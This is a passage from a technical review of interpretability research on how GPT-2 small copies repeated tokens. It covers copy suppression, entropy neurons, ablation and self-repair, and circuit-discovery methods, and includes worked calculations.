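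A late head that works this way attends to the position whose attention the induction score measures. Head 10.7 could therefore have a high induction score while doing the opposite of induction. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires copying, so it would exclude this head, but a list based on attention alone would not. This might be one reason Li and colleagues' list has 24 to 26 heads.

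The contributions are approximate, because they ignore that removing a head also changes the amount by which the final LayerNorm divides everything else. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared a slightly better version of this measure with the true direct effect of each head in GPT-2 small. On 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. An error that large could easily reorder heads with similar contributions, but it is less likely to reverse the sign of a contribution that stands out, such as 10.7.

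### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that 10.7 has one main job on all kinds of text, which is to lower the logits of tokens that the model is about to copy. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and". It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components raise the logit of "love", because the word has already appeared.
2. At "and", the query of head 10.7 reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
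3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

On the repeated-token task, the same steps would make the model's prediction worse. The induction heads would raise the logit of "seven", the right answer, and head 10.7 would then attend to "seven" in the first block and lower that logit.

Part of the evidence comes from the weights alone. Write u_s for the unembedding vector of token *s*, and e′_t for the output of the first MLP when it receives only token *t*. (In GPT-2 small this output represents a token's identity better than the original embedding does.) Two tables then describe the head:

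match(s, t) = u_sᵀ W_QK e′_t

effect(s, t) = u_sᵀ W_OV e′_t

The first gives the attention score between a prediction of token *s* and an earlier token *t*, and the second gives the change in the logit of *s* when the head attends to *t*. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the earlier token with the highest attention score for a predicted token is that same token. For 84.7%, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it.

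The first result may be flawed because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a duplicate-token head, which matches the *current* token, might also pass the test. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced u_s with e′_s. The matches became much weaker, which suggests that head 10.7 responds more to predicted tokens than to current ones.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where 10.7 reduced the loss most, and 80% of the sample fitted all three steps. They then replaced the head with a stripped-down version. It could only lower the logits of tokens it attended to, and among the earlier tokens it could use only the 5% that the model was already predicting most strongly. Their score compares the stripped-down head with no head at all:

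share explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(head's direct effect removed)

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal predictions. The stripped-down head explained 76.9% of the original's effect.

That figure falls to 45% when it is measured by the absolute change in loss on each token. The explanation of the head's attention is also less complete than that of its output. When the researchers let the attention depend only on how strongly the stream pointed towards each token's unembedding vector, the share explained was 25%. It rose to 61% after they allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. Copy suppression therefore looks like 10.7's main function on ordinary text, but something besides the predicted token also affects its attention.

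Repeated sequences provide much less evidence. Head 10.7 had the strongest negative induction score in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, and also the strongest copy-suppression score on IOI. Across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, the two scores were strongly correlated among heads that were positive on both. This comparison excludes heads that were positive on only one score, so the correlation may somewhat overstate the support for the theory. The scores show that 10.7 counteracts the prediction of the correct token on the repeated-token task, but not that it does so by attending to what the induction heads have predicted.

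IOI provides some evidence for that step. Wang and colleagues scored heads by their effect on the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. When they knocked out the name-mover heads, both negative heads lowered this difference less, and 10.7 even began to raise it. 10.7 could still be only lowering the logits of predicted tokens, since suppressing the wrong name would also raise the difference. This kind of compensation also makes ablations harder to interpret. The matching experiment on random tokens would ablate the induction heads and check whether 10.7 stops attending to "seven".

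Head 11.10 also performs copy suppression, one layer after head 10.7. When 10.7 lowers a token's logit, 11.10 has less left to suppress, so 11.10 suppresses more if 10.7 is removed. Removing either head alone will therefore understate how much the two together reduce copying.

### How entropy neurons lower confidence

Copy suppression lowers the logit of a particular token, whereas entropy neurons scale down all the logits. These neurons rely on an unusual property of the unembedding, which Stolfo and colleagues found by computing its singular values. The singular values measure how strongly each of 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream affects the logits. They drop almost to zero after about the 755th, so roughly a dozen directions hardly affect the logits. Six neurons in the last MLP have large output vectors that lie almost entirely in these directions.

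Such a neuron would do nothing if the unembedding came straight after it, but the final LayerNorm comes first. Split the stream, after subtracting its mean, into a part *r* that affects the logits and a part *a* in the quiet directions. Leaving out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift,

logits ≈ W_U r / σ, where σ² = (‖r‖² + ‖a‖²) / 768

When an entropy neuron makes *a* longer, σ grows and every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the tokens stays the same. If *a* grows from zero to half the length of *r*, σ rises by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12. If the correct token's logit was 12.3 above all the others, which gives it a probability of 0.81, its lead shrinks to 11.0 and its probability falls to 0.54.

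To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its mean on ordinary web text, first letting σ change and then holding it constant. Holding σ constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed most of the effect for the entropy neurons, around 80% in GPT-2 small. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm's division and found that the entropy neurons had become inactive. The small model's loss on web text was only 0.07 nats higher than that of a version fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm. GPT-2 small can evidently predict ordinary text nearly as well without this mechanism, at least after some retraining.

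### The link to induction heads

Stolfo and colleagues then looked at repetition, using their duplicated web text. (An appendix gives the number of passages as 500, not 100.) In the second copy, the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers limited each neuron's activation in turn to its average from the first copy. Limiting neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. But limiting 11.584 or 11.2123 raised the entropy slightly, so these two neurons seem to make the model a little more confident during repetition.

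A 70% cut in entropy can correspond to a fairly small change in probability. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.55 nats. If the entropy falls by 70% and the ten stay equal, the right token's probability rises to about 0.98 and its loss falls from 0.11 to 0.02 nats. So although neuron 11.2378 has a large influence on how certain the model is, it doesn't necessarily make the model much less accurate.

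The neuron's activation depends on the induction heads. It averaged about 9 in the second copy, but fell to about 4 with start-token ablation of head 5.1. Ablating 5.5 or 6.9 alone made little difference, but ablating both together with 5.1 brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Ablating other heads in layers 5 and 6 that also attend mostly to the start token had little effect. It makes some sense that 5.1 matters most, since Kissane and colleagues found that it responds mainly to longer matches, which are better evidence of repeating text than a single repeated token.

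The neuron could be responding to the particular token that 5.1 predicts or to a general sign that the sequence is repeating. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced 5.1's output with its average over the second copy, which carries no information about the particular token. The activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. Start-token ablation also removes the token-specific information, but it lowers the activation to 4. Most of 5.1's influence on the neuron must therefore come from something common to its outputs throughout the second copy. But adding the same average output in the first copy hardly activated the neuron, so this signal isn't enough by itself.

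The induction heads' signal also seems to reach the neurons indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was weak and often had the wrong sign, while head 11.8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed much more. The induction heads affect neuron 11.2378, but researchers haven't traced the path between them.

Neuron 11.2870 is the exception, with a strong direct contribution from the induction heads. It is active for the first few tokens of a repetition, and then its activation falls. Ablating head 5.1 made the neuron less active at the start and more active later, which suggests that the head first raises the neuron's activation and then lowers it. This would make the model predict a repeat less confidently after "Mr. Smith … Mr.", where a different name could easily follow, and more confidently once several tokens have matched.

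None of these experiments used random tokens, and the effects were smaller on natural repetition. In 1,000 web passages that contained a six-token phrase twice, limiting neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 20%.

### Why restrain a correct prediction?

On the repeated-token task, the second block always repeats the first, so lowering the probability of the copied token always raises the loss. Suppose that in ordinary text a repeated phrase continues as before only 90% of the time. Raising the copied token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.10 nats when the phrase does continue. When it doesn't, every other token is ten times less likely, which raises the loss by 2.30 nats. On average, the more confident model's loss is 0.14 nats higher. A model trained on such text would therefore do best with slightly lower confidence, and its confidence might stay lower on a repeated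 random sequence, where this is unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues offered this hedging explanation for the negative heads as speculation. The evidence is better for neuron 11.2378. When Stolfo and colleagues limited the neuron on ordinary web text, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model expected "Mes" to continue with "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The neuron's effect on ordinary text therefore matches the hedging explanation, though this doesn't show that training produced the neuron for that reason.

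The evidence on head 10.7 is more mixed. McDougall and colleagues found that it raises entropy and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. (They also write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this and is probably a slip.) The head lowers the average loss on OpenWebText, but it worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. They say its effect on confidence could be incidental.

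They suggest two other reasons why such heads might form. Most words become more likely once they have appeared, so early heads may learn to copy too readily, and a later head could correct for this. The heads might instead offset a built-in tendency to predict the current token again, which GPT-2 small has because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The second theory can't fully explain copy suppression, which also occurs, though more weakly, in Pythia models that use separate matrices.

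Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying when the context is wrong. They used prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" and fixed the neurons' activations at their average values. In Microsoft's Phi-1.5, 0.4% of the answers that had followed the model's own knowledge switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In GPT-2, 3.3% of such answers switched. These effects are real but small, as the mechanism would predict, because the test counts only the model's top answer, and a neuron that scaled all the logits equally could never change that answer. The few switches must come from other effects of these neurons.

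Two studies of other models are relevant to the theories about 10.7. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes toy models in which one head copies and another suppresses in the same layer. The suppressing head can't read the copying head's output, so it can't be reacting to an earlier mistake, but it still improves the model's calibration. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a preprint, tracks the head that most suppresses a repeated name in each of three models, with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, over the course of training. Copying the repeated name was already harmful before the suppression developed. That order fits both the theory that suppression corrects indiscriminate copying and the theory that it is a hedge, since a model has no copied prediction to hedge until it has learned to copy.

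## How much of the behaviour do the known heads account for?

Researchers have tied several kinds of heads to copying in GPT-2 small, but this doesn't establish how much of the 12.40-nat induction gain depends on them. The best measurements come from Wang, who removed sets of heads and recorded how much of the gain disappeared. His results need careful interpretation because one head can often compensate for the loss of another.

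### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a set of heads tests whether the set is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the model loses the behaviour without it. Ablating everything else tests whether the set is sufficient, meaning that the model keeps the behaviour with only those heads. Neither property implies the other, and both come in degrees.

Suppose a model has two heads, P and Q, and either can copy tokens perfectly by itself. The model scores 100 when it is intact or missing just one of these heads, but 0 when it is missing both. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, when the model needs at least one of them to copy tokens.

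Wang and colleagues used a similar example to motivate three criteria for their IOI circuit. M is the whole model, C is the proposed circuit and K is a set of components inside C. F is the average score when only the components in brackets work normally and the rest are mean-ablated. The symbol \ means "without".

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every K

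minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

In the two-head example, a circuit containing only P is faithful, since it scores 100, the same as the model. It isn't complete, because removing P lowers the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's at 100. A circuit containing both heads meets all three criteria. P passes the minimality test because the score depends on it once Q has been removed.

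The IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, so it was fairly faithful. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no large gap between circuit and model, but a search that built up the worst subset one component at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was closer to the full model's score, yet even random subsets showed that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes all the relevant heads.

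### Removing heads from GPT-2 small

Wang used mean ablation on his 32 repeated prompts, with five layer-matched random sets as controls for each set of heads. Removing the five induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) raised the second-block loss from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, while the first-block loss barely moved, from 12.61 to 12.51. The share of the gain destroyed is then

1 − (12.51 − 7.65) / (12.61 − 0.21) = 1 − 4.86 / 12.40 = 60.8%

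None of the random sets of five heads destroyed more than 1.4%, so the damage comes from which heads were chosen, not how many.

The model could achieve the remaining 39% of the gain without copying tokens in order. A loss of 7.65 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 2,100 for the correct token, and a model could match that by spreading 6% of its probability evenly over the 128 tokens of the first block. Measuring how often the model ranks the correct token first would show whether it still copies some tokens accurately.

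Wang then removed other parts of a group of 30 heads, which he had found by clustering heads according to how strongly their weights couple. The group contains the five induction heads, the previous-token head 4.11 and 24 others.

| Heads removed | Gain destroyed | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 nats |
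| 4.11 alone | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 nats |
| The 24 others | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 nats |
| 4.11 and the 24 others | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 nats |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 nats |

Repeating the experiment with different random seeds changed the figures by at most 1.1 percentage points, although nobody seems to have replicated them independently.

The most informative comparison is between removing 4.11 and the 24 other heads separately and removing them all together. The separate removals eliminate 1.9% and 13.5% of the gain, which adds up to 15.4%, but the joint removal eliminates 72.9%. Removing 4.11 therefore reduces the gain by 1.9 points when the 24 are present and by 59.4 points when they are absent. This is a weaker version of the example with P and Q, and it suggests that some of the 24 can do most of what 4.11 does. Other previous-token heads, such as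 2.2 and 3.3, are the obvious candidates if they belong to the group. Removing only those heads along with 4.11 would test this. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight or nine previous-token heads together nearly ended copying in three larger models, but those models predicted the repeated token correctly less than 5% of the time even before the removal.

The 13.5% is less reliable than the other figures. One of the five random sets of 24 heads destroyed 36.1% of the gain, nearly three times as much as the 24 known heads. The matching only fixes how many heads come from each layer, so that set may have included some of the induction heads. Whatever the reason, the 13.5% is no evidence that the 24 known heads are special when 4.11 is intact. The 72.9% is much stronger evidence, because no random set of 25 destroyed more than 3.5%.

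The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects add up to 133.7% of the gain, but removing all 30 destroys only 94.7%. This overlap isn't good evidence that the induction heads depend on the others. Such dependence would explain some overlap, since an induction head that can't find the match is not much use, but the gain also has little room to fall below zero. If one removal left 39% of the gain and the other left 27% of the remainder, the two together would leave 11%, compared with the actual 5%. The result for 4.11 and the 24 others still holds under the same check, because independent proportional effects would destroy about 15% of the gain, far less than 72.9%.

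No single percentage of the gain can be attributed to the induction heads, because the effect of removing them depends on whether the other 25 heads are still present. Removing the induction heads first destroys 60.8% of the gain, while removing them after the other 25 destroys a further 21.8 percentage points. Averaged over the two orders, the loss is about 41% for the induction heads and 53% for the other 25. These averages add up to the total loss from removing both groups, but they don't show how much each group's importance depends on the other.

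With all 30 heads removed, the loss is 12.41 nats in the first block and 11.76 in the second, so repetition makes the correct token only about twice as probable. Removing the heads lowers the first-block loss by just 0.20 nats, so the gap between the blocks shrinks almost entirely because the model predicts the second block less well.

Removing the 30 heads also raises the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 40%. Removing the five induction heads raises the loss by 0.09 nats, which lowers that probability by 9%. Part of the 0.51 nats may come from the model's reduced ability to copy, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases. The 30 heads are also a fifth of the model's total, and Wang doesn't list the increase on ordinary text from removing 30 random heads, so it is unclear whether 0.51 nats is unusually high.

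### The contribution of neurons

These head ablations leave the MLPs running. To test whether MLP neurons also matter, Wang ranked them by how strongly their output weights couple to the queries, keys and values of the five induction heads. Fixing the top 1,000 neurons at their average activations removed 19.5% of the gain, compared with at most 0.9% for random sets from the same layers. The same intervention added 0.11 nats to the loss on ordinary text, compared with 0.05 for the random neurons.

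No small group of neurons was critical. Ablating the top 100 destroyed 0.6% of the gain, ablating the top 300 destroyed 3.4%, and adding the next 700 destroyed another 16 points. As with head 4.11 and the 24 heads, the model tolerates small losses much better than large ones. Many of the most strongly coupled neurons are in layer 4, just before the first of the five induction heads.

The 1,000 neurons are only 2.7% of the model's total, but a circuit made up entirely of heads would leave them out, along with any other neurons that help with copying without connecting directly to these five heads. Adding the 19.5% to the figures for heads could count some of the same effect twice, because the neurons may work largely through the induction heads.

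### Redundancy and self-repair

A model can still perform a task after losing a head if other heads were already doing the same job, or if later components change what they do and make up for some of the loss. This second effect is known as self-repair.

Spare capacity might be enough to explain the result for 4.11. Suppose an induction head gives the correct position an attention score 12 higher than each of 255 alternatives, and two previous-token heads each contribute 4 to that advantage. The correct position then gets 99.8% of the attention. Removing one previous-token head lowers the advantage to 8 and the attention to 92%, and removing both lowers them to 4 and 18%. The first removal therefore has much less effect than the second, even though no other head has changed its output to compensate.

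Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing two changes:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect on that logit

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Researchers found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, including GPT-2. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct logit even went up when they removed a helpful head.

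Part of the effect comes from the final LayerNorm. Let S be the number by which it divides the residual stream before the ablation, and S′ the number afterwards. If nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the LayerNorm scale falls from S to S′ and what remains of each logit is scaled up. If the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

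Removing a head can also cause anti-erasure, in which a later component that had been cancelling part of the head's output stops doing so. Head 10.7 could do this on the repeated-token task, which would make the induction heads look less important than they are.

Rushing and Nanda say that, anecdotally, previous-token and induction heads "don't seem to be self-repaired", which seems to conflict with the small effect of removing head 4.11. They give no data, but the claim could still be true. They measure a head's direct effect on the logits, whereas 4.11 matters mainly through what it sends to other heads. And if heads 2.2 and 3.3 were already supplying the same information, removing 4.11 would not require any repair.

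### Telling the two apart

Freezing a head's output can distinguish redundancy from self-repair. A researcher removes one set of heads and holds another head at the output it had in the intact model. If the score falls further than it did with the removal alone, the frozen head had been changing its output to compensate.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for self-repair in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Removing the three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is good causal evidence of self-repair, though on a different task from the repeated-token one.

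Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing useful, so ordinary methods would miss it. They instead measure each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This score ranked a known IOI backup above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The same comparison in Wang's experiment shows that 4.11's effect grows by 57.5 points when the 24 other heads are removed.

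Gong and colleagues also applied their score to repeated tokens. They removed sets of induction heads and duplicate-token heads, and used the freezing test to measure which other heads compensated. Across these and two kinds of IOI heads, the rank agreement between the score and the measured compensation was positive in 11 of 12 cases, but it averaged only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score is therefore a weak predictor of which heads compensate outside the well-studied IOI case, and a positive rank agreement doesn't show that the compensation is large. Freezing the other heads while removing head 4.11 would test more directly whether self-repair explains Wang's 1.9%.

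### How the choice of ablation changes the answer

Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance, but Rushing and Nanda show that it can also understate it. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Only the final LayerNorm could have caused this, because no other component came after the head.

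Mean and resample ablation reduce this problem but don't remove it. Rushing and Nanda studied another last-layer head in the same model, looking at the tokens where it helped most. The LayerNorm divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, their method identified the IOI backups slightly better, so those backups are not an artefact of rescaling.

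The choice of text to average over also matters. Stolfo and colleagues averaged head 5.1's output over the second block alone, which kept its general signal that text is repeating. Wang's average over both blocks removes that signal, so some of the 60.8% might come from losing it. Replacing the heads' outputs with their second-block average would show how much.

There seems to be no published comparison of zero, mean and resample ablation for these five heads on repeated random tokens, so the percentages can only be taken to describe mean ablation. With another method, a gap as large as the one between 60.8% and 1.4% would probably remain, but the exact shares might change.

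### Are the known heads sufficient?

Removing the 30 heads shows that the other 114 can barely copy without them, but it doesn't show that the 30 could copy on their own. Wang calls the group responsible for virtually all of the model's induction, which is reasonable if it means that the heads are necessary but too strong if it means that they are sufficient.

The random controls don't settle this either. Removing about 30 heads elsewhere in the model reduced the gain by at most 4.9%, so most of the other heads are dispensable in groups of that size. But removing 4.11 alone also had almost no effect. The remaining 114 heads could include several that supply the same essential information, and small random sets would rarely include all of them. Layer 0 is one place to look, because its heads help build the token representations that later heads match.

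A direct test would leave the 30 heads and all the MLPs unchanged and replace the outputs of the other 114 heads with their average outputs. If the second-block loss stayed near 0.21 nats, the 30 heads and the MLPs would be enough to do the task. Nobody appears to have published such a test for GPT-2 small on this task. The 87% figure for the IOI circuit comes from a similar procedure, but that circuit performs a different task.

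The closest test of induction heads uses a much smaller model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input showed two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label, which it did 99.99% of the time.

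Removing head 3, the strongest of the eight second-layer heads, lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then kept one second-layer head at a time and switched off the other seven. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Heads that attended more accurately to the right label also did better alone, a relationship that the single removals had hidden. The researchers therefore warn against relying only on removal.

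Singh and colleagues trained their model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, yet this redundancy still appeared. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. It may still have contributed there, but redundancy can develop without it.

The numbers don't apply directly to GPT-2 small. Singh and colleagues' model could get 50% by guessing between the two labels it had just seen, and the test left the first layer intact. In GPT-2 small, the head has to help pick one token out of 50,257, and its output passes through several more layers. But it would be easy to run the same experiment by ablating four of the five induction heads and leaving the rest of the model intact. If 5.1 or 5.5 could keep the second-block loss low by itself, the 60.8% would reflect the loss of several interchangeable heads. If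 neither could, the model would need more than one of the five.

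## What do different interpretability methods find on this task?

Most of the experiments so far began with heads that researchers already suspected of copying. Other methods start from the whole model and return a short list of heads, connections or directions. Some change activations and observe how the output changes, one follows attention through a single run, and others analyze the weights without running the model. Only Manvi and Tajreen and Wang measured how much less GPT-2 small copied after they removed what their methods had selected. The evidence for the other methods comes mostly from IOI or from smaller models, and each 2026 result below comes from a single preprint.

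### Automated search by patching

Search methods treat the model as a graph. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual graph for GPT-2 small, which has 158 nodes: the 144 heads, the 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits. An edge carries one node's output to the input of a later node, and each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. A head in layer *l* can read from the token input and from 13 nodes in each earlier layer, so each of its three inputs has 13*l* + 1 incoming edges. Including the edges into the MLPs and the logits, the graph has 32,491 edges.

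K-composition between attention heads 4.11 and 5.5 is an edge from 4.11's output to 5.5's keys. A search over edges like this one could therefore produce the map of connections that is still missing for this task.

The best-known search algorithm is ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each (for this task, one with unrelated tokens in the first block), and a threshold. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

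1. Choose a node and one of the edges into it.
2. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than the threshold, leave the edge cut for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for earlier nodes.

The edges that remain after testing form the circuit. Each test takes one run of the model, so searching GPT-2 small can take up to about 32,000 runs over the prompts.

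ACDC's induction test reportedly used a two-layer model, so it doesn't show which edges the algorithm would keep in GPT-2 small. Redundancy in GPT-2 small would make the result hard to interpret. Removing head 4.11 alone reduces the induction gain by only 1.9%, so with a loose threshold ACDC could cut 4.11's edges early. A substitute such as 2.2 would then become essential, and ACDC would keep its edges. If ACDC tested 2.2 first, the circuit might contain 4.11 instead. Either circuit could reproduce the model's predictions well, but it would leave out a head that normally contributes.

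Edge attribution patching, from Syed and colleagues, replaces these separate tests with an estimate from gradients. It takes the same prompts as ACDC and works in three steps:

1. Run the original and corrupted prompts, and record what each edge carries in both.
2. Run one backward pass to find how sensitive the output measure *L* is to the input of each node.
3. Score each edge, and keep those with the largest scores.

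The score is a first-order estimate of what patching the edge would do:

effect ≈ (z_corrupted − z_original) · ∂L/∂z

Here *z* is the vector that the edge carries. A few passes are therefore enough to score every edge in the graph, but the estimate relies on the output changing linearly between the two values, and softmax is nonlinear.

Suppose a prompt has 100 positions and the right one scores 8 above the others, which gives it 0.97 of an induction head's attention. If the corrupted prompt removes the whole advantage, that attention falls by 0.96, to 0.01. The gradient at the original value is only 0.031, so the estimated fall is 8 × 0.031, or 0.25. With an advantage of 5, the attention falls by 0.59, but the estimate is 1.2. The method would rate the weaker match as nearly five times as important as the stronger one, although losing the stronger match reduces attention more.

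A later variant uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original values. With five evenly spaced points, it estimates 0.96 for the stronger match, which is almost exactly right. It requires a few more passes, and researchers still need to run a real patching experiment to confirm the edges it ranks highest.

MechRL builds on this variant. Khadka trained a small network by reinforcement learning to prune the graph, rewarding it for removing edges while keeping the circuit faithful. The faithfulness score compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

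f = 1 − D(circuit) / D(no edges)

At each step the network cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts all of one node's outgoing edges, or stops. The aim was to train one network that would work on new behaviours without a new search.

Induction is not among the twelve behaviours Khadka used to train the network or the seven held back for testing. The training behaviours are four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, in which the model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The test behaviours cover pronouns, subject-verb agreement, acronyms, two kinds of syllogism, capital cities and multiple choice. On these, after brief extra training, the network returned circuits of 290 to 700 edges with faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995.

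The design doesn't rule out repeated tokens, but the network can only prune a preselected set of the 3,000 edges with the highest attribution scores. If that ranking missed the edge from 4.11 to 5.5, the network could not add it. Khadka also concedes that a separate search for each behaviour still produces smaller circuits with less compute.

### Following attention through one run

Manvi and Tajreen's method, attention routing, needs much less computation than any of these searches. Its inputs are one prompt and the correct next word. In this method, a link is one head's attention from one position to an earlier one.

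1. Run the prompt once and score each link by A(i, j) · ‖v_j‖, the attention weight times the length of the value vector at the earlier position. Ignore links to the start token and from a token to itself.
2. Keep the 15 highest-scoring links into the last position.
3. Do the same at the positions those links came from, going back up to four steps.
4. Set the kept attention weights to zero, rescale each head's remaining weights to sum to one, and measure how far the logit of the expected word falls.
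5. Repeat step 4 with ten random sets of links of the same size.

On 100 short prompts such as "The cat sat. The cat", the method kept 71 links on average. Removing them lowered the logit of the expected word by 4.42, while removing random links lowered it by 0.09. The drop was larger for the selected links on every prompt. If the other logits had stayed the same, a fall of 4.42 would have cut the odds of the expected word by a factor of 83.

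Heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8 appeared in nearly every set, which fits the standard account well. In the example, an induction head attends from the last "cat" to "sat", and a previous-token head attends from "sat" to the first "cat", so tracing back two steps from the answer covers both links. But a duplicate-token head attends from the last "cat" to the first, and the method could keep that link too. The links show where information might have moved, but not whether it reached a later head's queries, keys or values, so the method can't distinguish K-composition from pointer arithmetic.

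Head 5.1 has the highest induction score in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, but Manvi and Tajreen don't list it among the heads that appear regularly. The prompts may explain its absence. GPT-2 uses different tokens for "The" at the start of a text and "The" after a space, so only "cat" repeats exactly in the example. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 responds weakly to a single matching token, while 5.5 responds strongly.

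On such short prompts, the backward walk seems to keep the strongest links at nearly every position, whether or not they lead to the answer. The example has six tokens, and five of them have an earlier token that a head could attend to. Keeping 15 links at each of those five positions would give 75, slightly more than the average of 71. For IOI, a 14-token sentence like the one about Mary and John allows at most 13 × 15 = 195 links, which is exactly the average that Manvi and Tajreen report for GPT-2 small.

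That makes the choice of control more important, and the control is weak because it draws links uniformly and most links carry little attention. Manvi and Tajreen concede that their selected sets remove far more attention than the random ones, and that they haven't measured how much of the gap this explains. Suppose the selected links have an average weight of 0.8 and the random ones 0.1. If damage were proportional to the attention removed, random links with the same total weight would lower the logit by about 0.7, still far less than 4.42. But damage may grow faster than that, because small losses do disproportionately little harm to GPT-2 small. Drawing random links with matching attention weights would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in attention removed.

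Changes to the method gave somewhat reassuring results. Keeping only 5 links per position was unreliable, but keeping 10 or more worked. Links from early layers alone produced most of the effect, while links from late layers alone did not, as expected if the essential steps happen in layers 4 to 7. Ranking links by attention alone, without the value vectors, worked nearly as well.

Attention routing takes one run to find the links and about a dozen more to check them, compared with 145 runs for patching every head separately. This makes it a good way to get a first list of candidates for a given prompt, though the list only sometimes includes the later heads that researchers have named.

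### Reading connections from the weights

Wang's map needs no prompts. It extends his coupling coefficient from K-composition to every possible connection in the model. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, then

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

For two heads, W is still the earlier head's W_OV, while R is the later head's transposed W_QK for Q-composition and its W_OV for V-composition. The same formula also applies to neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding. C can't exceed 1, and the chance level is still about 0.036.

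The coefficient has a geometric meaning. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into perpendicular directions of different strengths. Let q_l be the share of the writer's total squared strength along its output direction *l*, p_k the reader's share along its input direction *k*, and θ_kl the angle between them. Then

C² = sum over k and l of p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

C is therefore high only if both components concentrate on the same few directions. Two heads that used the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, would have a C of only √(1/64) = 0.125. Two components can therefore be closely connected even when C is far below 1.

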